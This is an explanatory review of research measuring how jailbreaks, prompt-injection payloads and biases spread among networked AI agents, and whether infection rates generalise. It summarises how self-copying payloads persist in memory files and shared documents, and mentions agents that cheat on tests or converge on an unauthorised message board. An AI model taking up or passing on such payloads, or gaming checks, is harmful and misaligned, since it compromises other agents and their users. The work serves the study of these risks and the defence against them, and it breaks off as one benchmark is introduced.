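# Measuring how unsafe behaviour spreads between AI agents, and whether the results hold outside the laboratory

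## Agents that infect one another and the epidemic terms used to measure it

Contagion between AI agents is the spread of a behaviour, instruction or belief from one agent to others through the messages, images and files they exchange. Researchers simulate this spread in populations of agents and describe it with epidemiological terms such as infected agents, recovery rates and reproduction numbers. They study it because agents increasingly work in teams, and an attacker who can reach only one agent might still compromise the rest. An agent that goes wrong without an attacker might do the same. A reliable measure of how readily this happens would help people decide how many agents to connect, and how closely. Simulations produce such figures fairly easily, but it is much harder to know whether the figures apply elsewhere.

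### Agents, harnesses and memory

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces a request, such as to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model takes in at its next step. The trained model inside the loop is called the base model, and many agents can run on the same one.

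The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, files, memory and permissions, and usually a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before other input. Definitions vary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a company that hosts open models, uses "harness" only for the loop and "scaffolding" for the system prompt and tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the developer of the Claude models, uses the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for studying contagion, since any of these parts could change what an agent does with a message.

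Anthropic also points out that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. An infection rate therefore applies only to that combination. If someone gives the same base model a different system prompt, or removes its access to files, the old rate may no longer hold.

A context normally lasts only as long as a session, so many harnesses add persistent memory, which is text or files that an agent keeps between sessions and reads again later. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a simulated team of coding agents that can each read and write a file called MEMORY.md, with one last chance to write in it before a context wipe. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "infectious jailbreak", gave each agent a store of recent chat text and an album of recent images. Both stores have a fixed length and drop their oldest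 item when full. The type of memory affects how long an agent stays infected. Harmful content can stay in a notes file until somebody deletes it, whereas a short album loses it after enough ordinary chats, and the agent "recovers" without having recognised the content as harmful.

### How one agent's output becomes another's input

Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A guide to attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this. For example, an agent may open a web page to look up a price, and the page could contain an instruction that enters the agent's context alongside the user's own. Prompt injection exploits this by using untrusted text to override a prompt from a more trusted party. The injection is indirect if the attacker plants the text in something the agent will fetch,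 such as a document, rather than typing it in.

A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model past the restrictions on its output, for instance to make it answer a request it would otherwise refuse. NIST classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user, which fits badly once agents communicate with each other. In *Agent Smith*, the jailbreak is an image that arrives from another agent. This route resembles an indirect injection even though the effect is a jailbreak, so the label on a study of contagion is a poor guide to what happened in it.

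An agent can pass content to another by sending it a direct message or by writing an artifact (a document, message or file) that the other opens later. It can also leave a note in persistent memory that its own next session will read. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, add tool outputs and writable online services to these routes, and stress that the agents need not belong to a team. Two agents with unrelated tasks may share a network, a workspace or an account, and either may pick up what the other leaves there.

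The content whose spread a researcher measures is the payload. A seed is an agent or artifact that carries the payload at the start of a run, and each successful transmission is a hop: hop 1 is infection from the seed, hop 2 takes the payload to the next agent in the chain. (The words need checking paper by paper. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "seed" for the payload itself.)

### Three things called contagion

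Studies that speak of infection among agents often have quite different processes in mind. The differences affect what a researcher can sensibly count.

A self-copying payload is content that makes its host pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call such an idea or goal a mind virus, and note that it may also change the host's behaviour in other ways, much as a biological virus produces symptoms. The copying can happen in two ways. In *Agent Smith*, one agent in each chat retrieves an image from its album and sends it with a question, and the receiving agent's album stores the image. The harness would do this with any image, so the receiving agent doesn't need to be persuaded. In *Mind Viruses*, the agent has to write the message or memory entry itself, so the spread depends on whether it takes up the idea.

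Gu and colleagues also distinguish carrying a payload from showing symptoms. An agent can hold the image without producing anything harmful in a given round of chat, and they count it as infected only when it both holds the image and produces something harmful.

**An unsafe plan can spread when a second agent continues it**, even if the payload contains no request to copy it and there is no attacker. Wu and colleagues distinguish originating an unsafe strategy from adopting one. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a test, starts fetching the restricted answers instead of solving the problem, and leaves its half-finished work in a shared folder. A second agent, which would rarely have thought of the shortcut itself, finds what looks like established work and continues it. If agents behave this way, a low rate of misconduct among agents working alone does little to predict the rate in a connected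 group.

Contagion requires an agent to pass a plan on as well as continue it. If the second agent finishes the job and leaves no trace that a third could find, the chain ends after one hop. An experiment that gives an agent a bad plan and records what it does next measures adoption, but onward spread needs a separate measurement.

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests how a bias passes down a line of agents. The researchers instruct the first agent to favour a three-digit number that its base model associates with an animal, such as the lion. That agent talks to a second, the second to a third, and so on, and the researchers then ask each agent for its favourite animal. Even after they discard conversations that mention lions, the agents are more likely to answer "lion", though the effect shrinks with distance from the first agent. The association is specific to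 the base model, so an agent running on a different one might pick up the preference for the number without favouring lions.

Weckbecker and colleagues argue that a subliminal bias avoids the weaknesses of two more familiar attacks. Text that an attacker has optimised string by string depends on exact wording, so it tends to stop working when an agent paraphrases it. An ordinary prompt injection survives paraphrase, but the attacker's aim is explicit in the text, which gives a filter something to detect.

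Papadopoulos and colleagues treat this kind of transfer as another mind virus that differs mainly in how it replicates. That definition is defensible but unhelpful for measurement, because a fading bias has no natural cutoff between infected and healthy agents. The researcher has to choose one, and the number of "infections" depends on that choice.

### Epidemic states and the threshold at 1

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, modelled what happens when one infected person enters a susceptible community, and showed that no epidemic starts below a certain population density. Their approach developed into compartmental models, which sort a population into states and use equations to track movement between them.

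Wu and colleagues apply the usual four epidemic states to agents. A susceptible agent has a clean context. An exposed agent has received the payload but has not yet acted on it or passed on anything harmful. An infected agent has taken up the payload, according to the test each study sets. A recovered agent has returned to safe behaviour, or somebody has reset or isolated it. These states describe sessions, and the model's weights stay fixed, so two agents on the same base model can be in different states at the same time.

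Epidemic terms fit agents imperfectly. In a disease model, exposed people are already infected and will become infectious, whereas an exposed agent may ignore what it received. Recovery also differs, because Kermack and McKendrick assumed that one infection gives complete immunity, but a recovered agent may catch the same payload again. A payload can therefore keep circulating in a population where a disease that gives immunity would have died out.

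A few quantities describe how infection spreads among agents. The adoption rate is the probability that an exposed agent becomes infected. The recovery rate is the probability per time step that an infected agent stops being infected, by itself or through intervention. The current infection ratio is the share of agents infected now, and the cumulative infection ratio is the share infected at any time so far. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects, and R0 is the value of R when all other agents are still susceptible.

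Suppose one of 1,000 agents is the seed. Each infected agent sends the payload to 6 others before it recovers, and 1 in 3 recipients becomes infected. Each infected agent therefore infects 2 more, so R0 is 2. The seed infects 2 agents, those infect 4, and those infect 8. After three hops, 15 agents have been infected, including the seed.

In a second hypothetical population of 1,000, there are 8 seeds and only 1 recipient in 12 takes up the payload. The 8 seeds send 48 messages and infect 4 agents, those 4 infect 2, and those 2 infect 1, so R0 is one half. The cumulative infection ratio is 15 in 1,000 in both runs, but the first outbreak is doubling at every hop and the second is nearly over. At an R0 of 1, each infected agent just replaces itself. An outbreak can grow if R0 is higher than that, and tends to die out if it is lower.

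An outbreak can grow, but is not certain to. If recipients in the first population respond independently, all 6 of the seed's messages fail about 9% of the time, and the outbreak ends without spreading beyond the seed. A single run is therefore weak evidence about R0, whether or not the outbreak spreads.

R also changes as an outbreak proceeds. If no agent can catch the payload twice, then once half of the first population has had it, only 3 of an agent's 6 messages reach susceptible agents, and one of those 3 agents takes it up. The effective reproduction number, which counts only the infections still possible, has fallen from 2 to 1, and from then on the outbreak shrinks, with many agents still uninfected.

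Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, list the three usual components of R0: how long a case stays infectious, how often it makes contact, and how likely each contact is to infect. The 6 messages in the example could be 3 an hour for 2 hours. If an operator resets infected agents after 1 hour, each sends only 3 messages and R0 drops to 1, with no change to the base model. They also warn that R0 measures neither speed nor severity. With an R0 of 2, infections could double every minute or every month, and the payload could be about whales or sabotage.

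Multiplying by R at each hop also assumes that an agent at hop 5 is about as infectious as one at hop 1, which does not hold for a bias that weakens as it passes from agent to agent.

### Why a correct measurement can still mislead

External validity is how far a result found in one setting holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, quote Campbell and Stanley, who asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to. Whether a study is right about its own setting is a separate question.

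Suppose a laboratory correctly measures the R0 of 2 above, in a simulation where each agent has 6 contacts and one in three recipients takes up the payload. A company then deploys the same agents, on the same base model and facing the same payload, but each agent's output reaches only 2 others. With the same uptake rate, R0 is two thirds and outbreaks die out. At another company, every agent posts to a board that 60 others read, and R0 is 20. The results differ because R0 is the number of contacts multiplied by the uptake rate, and the laboratory's number of contacts was chosen by whoever designed the simulation.

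In human disease, Delamater and colleagues find little evidence that an R0 applies outside the region where it was calculated, and they cite a review in which feasible values for measles range from 3.7 to 203.3. R0 may well transfer even less reliably between agent populations, since a developer can in an afternoon change which agents read each other's output. Wu and colleagues therefore treat R0 as something to estimate for each deployment.

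Stating the assumptions under which a result would hold outside the laboratory is more useful than adding a paragraph of caveats, because assumptions are easier to criticise. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of "threats", meaning lists of what might go wrong, and seldom states the assumptions that would allow a result to apply elsewhere. An operator can't check a caveat like "real systems may differ", but could use a week's logs to check the assumption that deployed agents read each other's output about as often as the simulated ones did.

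Measurement should proceed in order, because an error at an early step carries into every later one. A researcher should first define what counts as an infected agent and count the cases, then show that the payload passed between agents rather than that the agents failed independently. Fitting a compartmental model and estimating a reproduction number is worthwhile only after that. The researcher should then examine how much the estimate depends on the simulation: whether every agent ran on the same base model, how memory and contacts worked, which safeguards were missing, and whether somebody tuned the payload on the test population beforehand. The next step is to gather evidence from agents outside simulations, and the last is to apply the estimate to a particular deployed system.

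## Defining an infected agent and counting infections

A case definition is the rule for deciding who counts as a case of a disease. It may require symptoms, a positive test or both, and the number of cases depends on which it requires. Research on contagion between agents has no standard case definition. One study searches files for certain words, another asks a language model whether an agent's notes promote an ideology, and both call the result an infection rate.

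*AgentWorm* (2026) shows how much the infection rate for the same trials can vary with the definition of infection. The researchers tested self-copying payloads 2,250 times on five base models in OpenClaw, a harness for personal assistants. After each attempt, they searched the agent's configuration file for keywords from the payload. They then restarted the agent and checked the disk for files the payload's commands would have created. Finally, they sent the agent a routine request in a new channel and checked whether its reply contained the payload. With Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the payload got into the configuration file in 65% of trials, ran in 48% and went out to others in 55%. All three happened in 40%.

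The researchers use the 40% as their overall success rate, but the 55% of trials in which the agent passed the payload on is a better figure for predicting spread. In 15% of trials the agent passed it on but failed another test, probably because it blocked the commands. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and a definition that requires harm leaves them out even though they can infect others. The 48% is more useful to an operator who mainly fears damaging commands, and the 65% to one who has to clean up afterwards, because the payload doesn't go away by itself. In all 90 trials of a follow-up, it was still in the file after five restarts.

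### Where to look for an infection

A file on the disk is very strong evidence because nobody has to interpret it. But an agent leaves one only if it is both willing and able to act. If the harness doesn't allow the agent to run commands, it may adopt the payload completely and leave no file.

Infections that change an agent's beliefs or goals are harder to count, since there may be no action to check. Papadopoulos and colleagues have a language model read each agent's memory file at the end of a run and score it from 0 to 3 for how clearly it advocates the payload's ideology. Only a 3 counts as infection. They also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods noisy. They argue that the memory file is more likely to reflect what the agent is really pursuing, because the agent uses it partly as a private scratchpad.

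The method seems reasonable up to a point, but it needs an agent that takes notes. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to memory in the runs that tested a payload about AI welfare, so it was classified as healthy, although the researchers attributed the lack of notes mainly to limited ability. The cutoff also treats a score of 2 the same as a score of 0. Each ideology has its own scoring guidelines, so some of the difference when whale welfare spreads better than AI supremacy could come from the guidelines.

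Messages between agents are easier to collect than memories, but they may not show that an agent has changed. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked agents' beliefs in five small networks and found many shifts that did not appear in what the agents wrote. Neither a message filter nor a researcher counting cases from message logs would have detected those shifts.

Wu and colleagues count each pairing of an agent with a session as a separate case, so an agent that misbehaves in 2 of its 10 sessions counts as 2 cases in 10. Counting agents that were ever infected would instead give 1 in 1. Counting sessions suits agents that start each task with a clean context. If an agent has persistent memory, however, ten sessions that all read the same poisoned file are not ten independent cases.

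### Infection ratios in *Agent Smith*

Gu and colleagues introduced the infection ratio to this field in *Agent Smith*, which tracked a jailbreaking image as it moved between agents' albums. In each chat round, the simulation randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with an answerer. The questioner supplies the image, so infection can pass only from questioner to answerer. Each agent chats exactly once per round and is equally likely to be paired with any other agent.

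The researchers choose a harmful sentence in advance, and an agent counts as infected when it produces that sentence word for word. The current ratio covers only the present round, while the cumulative ratio covers all rounds so far.

In the standard test, the researchers seeded one of 256 agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that takes images and text. The results are for one version of the image, averaged over five harmful sentences. "Brief chats" are short and similar to one another. For "varied chats", the researchers told the agents to play assigned characters, which made the conversations longer and less predictable.

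| Measure | Brief chats, cumulative | Brief chats, current | Varied chats, cumulative | Varied chats, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected at round 8 | 23% | 14% | 17% | 10% |
| Infected at round 16 | 94% | 91% | 89% | 81% |
| Infected at round 24 | 99.6% | 99% | 99.5% | 98% |
| First round at 90% or more | 15 | 16 | 16.8 | 19 |

For comparison, an attacker who had to jailbreak agents separately, one per round, would have reached at most 32 of the 256 after 32 rounds.

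Gu and colleagues measure speed throughout by the round at which a ratio first passes 90%. This measure is convenient, but a run that never passes 90% has no such round, and averaging only the remaining runs makes the payload seem to spread faster than it does.

A cumulative ratio can never fall, so it cannot show recovery. When the researchers cut the album from ten images to two, agents lost the harmful image sooner. At round 16 of the varied chats, the cumulative ratio was 22 percentage points higher than the current ratio with the short album (76% versus 54%) and about 7 points higher with the long one. The cumulative ratio alone would hide most of this effect. In deployed systems, a falling current ratio may mean that agents are recovering or just that somebody is resetting them.

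### Runs that failed, or seemed to

In some *Agent Smith* runs with varied chats and a smaller permitted change to the image, the infection ratio rose slowly, dropped suddenly or stayed low throughout. To find out why, Gu and colleagues measured carrying the image and acting on it separately. Questioners that held the image still selected and sent it at a high rate, so it kept spreading between albums, but the chance that a carrier would produce the harmful sentence had fallen.

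By the study's definition, this was a population of healthy carriers. When the researchers read the chats, though, they found that many carriers were producing text very close to the target, with a few words changed or an irrelevant sentence added. They recounted using BLEU, which measures how closely two texts overlap, and accepted any score above 0.5. In the three failed runs they examined, the average scores at round 31 were 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63. They concluded that exact matching had understated the spread.

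The same chats therefore look like a failed attack under one matching rule and a partly successful one under another. Exact matching takes little compute and leaves no doubt about what counts as a match, so it gives a sensible lower bound on infections. Looser matching can overcount, because a reply that quotes the harmful sentence in order to reject it might also score above 0.5.

### The million-agent run had 1,024 seeds

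In the best-known experiment in *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues put the image into 1,024 albums in a population of about 1.05 million agents. They did this to save computing time, although the paper's abstract and opening figure describe the outbreak as starting from one agent. They also ran 131,072 agents with the image in 128 albums and 16,384 agents with it in 16, so the starting share was always 1 in 1,024. By round 22, the current infection ratios in the three populations, from largest to smallest, were 96.2%, 96.0% and 95.0%.

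This agreement is expected, because when any agent can meet any other, the course of a large outbreak depends on the share of agents infected and hardly at all on the number infected. The three runs are close to one experiment repeated at three sizes. They show that the simulation behaves the same way when it gets bigger, but they don't show an outbreak growing from one agent to a million.

Starting from one infected agent instead of 1,024 would have taken about 14 more rounds, according to the researchers' formula for ideal conditions. The outbreak could also have died out if that one agent failed to spread the infection, whereas 1,024 agents will almost never all fail.

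In this simulation the risk was probably small. Assuming it always selects the harmful image when it asks, a seed with a ten-image album loses that image without sending it only if it is randomly chosen to answer ten times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A single seed would therefore very likely have infected the million agents too, but later. Starting with 1,024 seeds would be much more misleading for a payload that few recipients take up, because most single introductions might die out and the run would never reveal it.

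### Holding the goal without the means to spread it

A payload that spreads through text usually has two parts, a goal and an instruction to pass the goal on. An agent may keep only one of them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) calls an agent goal-infected if its memory preserves the goal, and fully infected if its memory also preserves enough of the instruction to spread the goal further.

The study simulates 36 workflows in settings such as customer support, healthcare operations and planning social gatherings. Each has 3 to 12 people and lasts 10 to 20 time steps. Every person has a personal assistant running in OpenClaw, with private files and a memory file. The assistants can't message each other. They read, write and edit documents when their users ask, and the users share the documents. At the start, one document carries the payload and everything else is clean. The payload's goal ranges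 from a harmless preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software.

In the main experiments, the payload also includes an instruction to send each new document through an outside service, which inserts a fresh copy of the payload. The agent therefore has to preserve only a short instruction. The results measure how well the payload spreads with the service's help, and are weaker evidence of how well an agent can copy a long text unaided.

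The researchers ran each workflow twice on each of four base models. In the table, goal infection and full infection are the shares of agents infected in each sense. Hop survival, S(h), is the share of runs in which a chain of goal infections reaches at least hop h.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal infection | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
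| Full infection | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| S(1) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| S(2) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| S(3) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| S(4) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is clearly the most susceptible model by goal infection, at 0.98 against 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. It is slightly less susceptible than GPT-OSS-120B by full infection, at 0.71 against 0.73. More than a quarter of the DeepSeek agents held the goal without a usable instruction to spread it. The researchers explain that agents often keep the goal but reword the instruction. But their judge was supposed to accept paraphrases, so either some rewordings lost something essential or the judge was stricter than intended.

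The gap between goal infection and full infection also depends on the goal. The researchers repeated the experiment using only goals that would damage security, such as weakening a firewall or falsifying a compliance record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's goal infection fell to 0.91, but its full infection rose to 0.89. The researchers write that every measure was equal or lower with these goals, but their table shows that full infection rose for both this model and GPT-OSS-120B (from 0.73 to 0.80 for the latter). They ran each workflow only once, so the increases may be partly noise. Even so, it would be a mistake to estimate full infection by measuring goal infection with harmless payloads and applying a fixed discount.

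A language model labelled every memory and document, and a manual audit of its labels found no errors. The researchers later tested a separate detector on 54 memories that the model had labelled clean. The detector flagged 14, all of which contained the full payload. Both results can be right, because the model was checking whether the agent had written the payload during the current interaction, and so labelled payloads left over from earlier interactions as clean. These labels are a reasonable way to date new infections, but using them to count currently infected agents would give too low a number.

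### Chains that outlast the simulation

Hop survival distinguishes a payload that infects only one agent from one that keeps spreading. S(1) is the success rate of an ordinary indirect injection, because the first agent gets the payload from the document the attacker planted. Transmission between agents starts at hop 2. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 have similar survival at hop 1 (0.80 and 0.78), but by hop 4 Kimi's is nearly twice Luna's.

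Observed hop survival tends to be too low because a simulation can end before a chain does. If a chain reaches hop 3 in the last time step, it might have reached hop 4 given more time, but the observed S(4) counts it as a failure. Small populations have the same effect, since no chain in a three-person workflow can reach hop 4, however contagious the payload is. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, meaning the true depth is at least the recorded depth.

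In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a run counts as censored if every agent is infected at the end, or if the run ends within three time steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. Otherwise the researchers treat the chain as having stopped. They correct for censoring with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. The estimator works out the chance of continuing at each hop and multiplies these chances together:

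Corrected S(h) = S(1) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₕ₋₁/nₕ₋₁)

Here nⱼ is the number of runs that reached at least hop j, and dⱼ is the number that stopped there without being censored.

In a hypothetical example, ten runs all reach hop 1. Two stop there and one stops at hop 2. The simulation cuts off the other seven, two at hop 2 and five at hop 3. Five of the ten runs reached hop 3, so the observed S(3) is 0.50. The corrected S(3) is the chance of continuing past hop 1 times the chance of continuing past hop 2. Two of the ten runs stopped at hop 1, so the first chance is 8/10. Of the eight that reached hop 2, only one is known to have stopped, so the second is 7/8. The corrected S(3) is therefore 8/10 × 7/8, or 0.70.

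This correction overestimates S(3) because it keeps the two runs cut off at hop 2 in the denominator as if they had continued, though they never had a full chance to reach hop 3. The result, 0.70, is the share that would have reached hop 3 if both runs had done so, while 0.50 is the share if both had failed. Leaving them out of the calculation at hop 2 changes 7/8 to 5/6 and gives a corrected S(3) of 0.67.

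The difference is small here, but it can grow when most runs are censored, as 65 of 69 were for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After correction, an estimated 85% of its chains would still be active at hop 7. The workflows have fewer than eight people on average, so a chain of seven hops would have to pass through nearly everyone in a typical workflow. It's fair to conclude that the researchers almost never saw a DeepSeek chain fail. The 85% figure is based on four runs that stopped and the assumption that the other 65 would have behaved similarly with more time and more agents.

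The three-step window is another judgement call. It is the 90th percentile of the delays the researchers observed between hops, and changing it to two or four steps moved their estimates by at most 0.04. But they could only observe a delay if the next hop happened before the run ended, so long delays are probably underrepresented. In a larger simulation in the same study, one chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then infected five more agents, because the infected documents were still in circulation. If the run had ended during the pause, a three-step window would have counted the chain as finished. This error makes spread look shallower than it is. The generous denominator has the opposite effect, but there's no reason to expect the two to cancel.

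### One probability for every hop

The study also summarises each model with a single number, the per-hop continuation probability p. If p is the same at every hop, S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹. The study estimates p by dividing the number of successful hops after the first by that number plus the number of chains that stopped.

In the ten hypothetical runs, the three that ended at hop 2 contribute one successful hop each and the five at hop 3 contribute two each, which makes 13. Three chains stopped, so p is 13/16, or about 0.81, and the model predicts an S(3) of 0.66. The actual estimates of p were 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At Luna's rate, about half the surviving chains end every two hops.

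p is usually higher than the adoption rate, because a run continues if any branch of the outbreak continues. If three agents read an infected document and each has an independent 50% chance of taking up the payload, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. So the same payload and base model would give a higher p in an office where people share documents more widely.

The assumption that p stays constant is also doubtful when nothing restores the payload between hops. The researchers tested a version without the outside service on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and counted only full infections. The observed S(1), S(2) and S(3) were 0.38, 0.30 and 0.12. Agents that held the payload left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop, and about 65% at the second and third. The estimated p of 0.73 averages over this decline, so it would probably be too optimistic for long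 chains. (Only five documents carried the payload at the third hop, so the decline is itself uncertain.)

A limit on chain length causes the same problem as a limit on time. *AgentWorm* stopped every chain at five hops. Chains that spread through shared software packages averaged 4.8 hops, and chains in which agents had to write out the instructions themselves averaged 3.0. If the per-hop success rates of 0.96 and 0.74 held indefinitely, uncapped chains would average about 24 and 3 hops, a much larger difference. Nobody has shown that the rates would hold, but the 4.8 average is so close to the five-hop limit that it mostly reflects that limit.

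### When infection is a matter of degree

All of these methods require classifying each agent as infected or not, which is difficult with a fading bias like the one in *Thought Virus*. Weckbecker and colleagues instead measure how often each of six agents names the target animal as its favourite. They compare this rate with the model's ordinary rate and with the rate after a conversation about randomly chosen tokens instead of the number linked to the animal.

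The size of the measured effect depends on the comparison. Averaged over the numbers linked to lions, the first agent answered "lion" 427 times as often as the model ordinarily does, but only 20 times as often as after random tokens. For the last agent in the chain, the ratios were 3.1 and 2.1. Giving the agent almost any odd preference seems to make it more likely to say "lion".

Multiples like these can also make a rare answer sound common. The most effective number raised the first agent's rate 1,386-fold. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the ordinary rate must have been below 0.08%. The same number raised the last agent's rate 9.4-fold, so that agent answered "lion" less than 1% of the time.

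One possible threshold is to count an agent as infected if its answers differ detectably from those given after random tokens. By that test, the bias reached the fourth agent for six of the ten animals studied, and the last agent for three. If an infected agent must instead name the animal in most of its answers, the last agent in the lion chain falls far short. The detectable-difference test also has a flaw. Asking each agent more questions makes smaller differences detectable, so a researcher could count more agents as infected without changing anything about them.

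The study's safety result needs the same care. The researchers looked for numbers that made a model more accurate ("truthful") or less accurate ("deceitful") on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave one to the first of three agents. The third agent averaged 73.8% when the first received a "deceitful" number and 74.2% when it received a "truthful" one. This 0.4-point difference is statistically significant but very small. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so most of the drop of about five points came from something other than the deceitful bias. For the version at the ICML conference, Weckbecker and colleagues changed "viral misalignment" in the title to "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the evidence better.

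Biases do not always fade steadily, either. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) measures how far agents' decisions diverge after researchers inject a bias into one of them. Injecting the first agent in a chain produced about 25% divergence in the second, while injecting the second produced 32% in the third, though both were one hop away. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), demographic bias grew in every network layout tested as agents built on each other's reasoning. If a payload grows like this, a fixed threshold could classify the first few agents as healthy and the later ones as infected, so the infection would appear to start in the middle of the chain.

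For a graded effect, it makes more sense to report the measured quantity at each hop, alongside a control that differs only in the payload, before setting a threshold for infection. If a model of the outbreak then requires a count, the researcher can report it at several thresholds to show how much the result depends on the threshold chosen.

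## Telling transmission from agents failing independently

Suppose an operator gives ten agents the same coding task, and four of them fetch restricted answers instead of solving it. The four may have copied one another. But if all ten run on the same base model with the same system prompt, and the task includes a test that no honest solution can pass, each may have found the shortcut independently. An infection ratio of 40% fits both explanations. Isolating the first offender would help only if the others learned the shortcut from it.

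Researchers who study people have long had this problem. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him. The two may have become friends because both like thrills. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it is collapsing and jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Ian was following Joey's example.

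Their main argument concerns a hidden trait that affects both who befriends whom and how people behave. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ian does too. It therefore helps predict Ian's jump whether or not Joey influenced him. More data of the same kind can't separate influence from similarity, and neither can controlling for Ian's past behaviour. A researcher has to measure the trait or make strong assumptions about it.

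Agent logs record who reads whose files, but this is not enough to establish influence. Even if B reads A's files, A never reads B's, and B's behaviour follows A's more closely than the reverse, A may not have influenced B. Shalizi and Thomas tested this kind of inference on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. Each direction should have had the larger estimated effect about half the time. Instead, the same direction had the larger estimate in about 77% of 5,000 simulations. People preferred to name friends with middling values of a hidden trait, so the named friends differed systematically from the people naming them. Agent teams could easily have a similar difference, for example if all the workers read the files of a lead agent whose system prompt differs from theirs.

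Agents are much easier to study than people in one respect, because the researcher usually knows the base model, prompt and task, and can run the same agents again with one of these changed. Someone who has only the logs of a deployed system can't do this. Wu and colleagues discuss OpenAI agents that converged on an unauthorised message board, and point out that shared inputs or independent discovery might explain the convergence as well as a hidden channel would.

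Mixing base models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. These studies measured wrong answers rather than misconduct, but their results make coincidence a more plausible explanation for shared misbehaviour than it would be among unrelated systems.

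The useful measure is therefore how much more often agents agree than they would by coincidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates this for wrong answers. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compare this with the agreement expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. They include other models because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, just as some tasks have one especially tempting shortcut.

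### Controls for a common cause

The simplest control is to run the same population without a seed. If 30% of agents take the shortcut anyway, a rate of 40% in seeded runs is much weaker evidence of transmission. Running the agents in isolation also helps, because isolated runs measure only independent failures, whereas connected runs without a seed also include any spread from a spontaneous failure.

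These baselines matter most for behaviour that agents could plausibly invent on their own. Two agents might easily find the same way to cheat on a test, but they are unlikely to produce the same attacker's web address by chance.

In randomised exposure, the researcher chooses at random which agents receive the payload. Otherwise, the agents that open a suspicious file may be the ones already inclined to act on it. *Agent Smith* partly randomises exposure by pairing agents at random, so an agent's contacts don't depend on its traits.

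Experiments also need to control the amount of exposure. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested whether several sources sway a population of agents more than one source does, and found no reliable advantage when the number of adversarial impressions was held fixed. According to the study, posts from one run should not be treated as independent samples. Ten runs with 100 agents each provide ten observations of an outbreak, so a confidence interval should be based on ten observations rather than 1,000.

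The seed agent may have a real effect without any onward transmission. In the simulated coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, the seed could normally message all five other agents. A fully infected team could mean that the seed infected all five and those five infected nobody, which epidemiologists call a common-source outbreak. In a second layout, the seed could message only one agent, so any infection among the other four required a second hop. Adoption was low because payloads tuned on the fully connected team usually failed at the second hop, but some got through.

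For researchers who have only logs, Shalizi and Thomas sketch a method that doesn't use the network of connections between agents. It splits the population into random halves, checks whether the past behaviour of one half helps predict the behaviour of the other, and averages the results over many splits. The method has little statistical power. It also assumes that nothing outside the network affects both halves at once, so if a broken test made every agent fail on the same afternoon, the result would look like contagion.

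### RogueHandoff-20

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab used paired conditions, so each scenario serves as its own control. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 simulated jobs, such as releasing software, approving refunds and preserving legal records. Each job gives the agent four tools. Two are read-only and show the item awaiting action and the rule that forbids the harmful option, a third carries out the harmful action, and the fourth completes the job safely. A protected ledger records what the agent does. A run counts as harmful only if the agent carries out the forbidden action on the exact target, so harmful text and failed attempts don't count.

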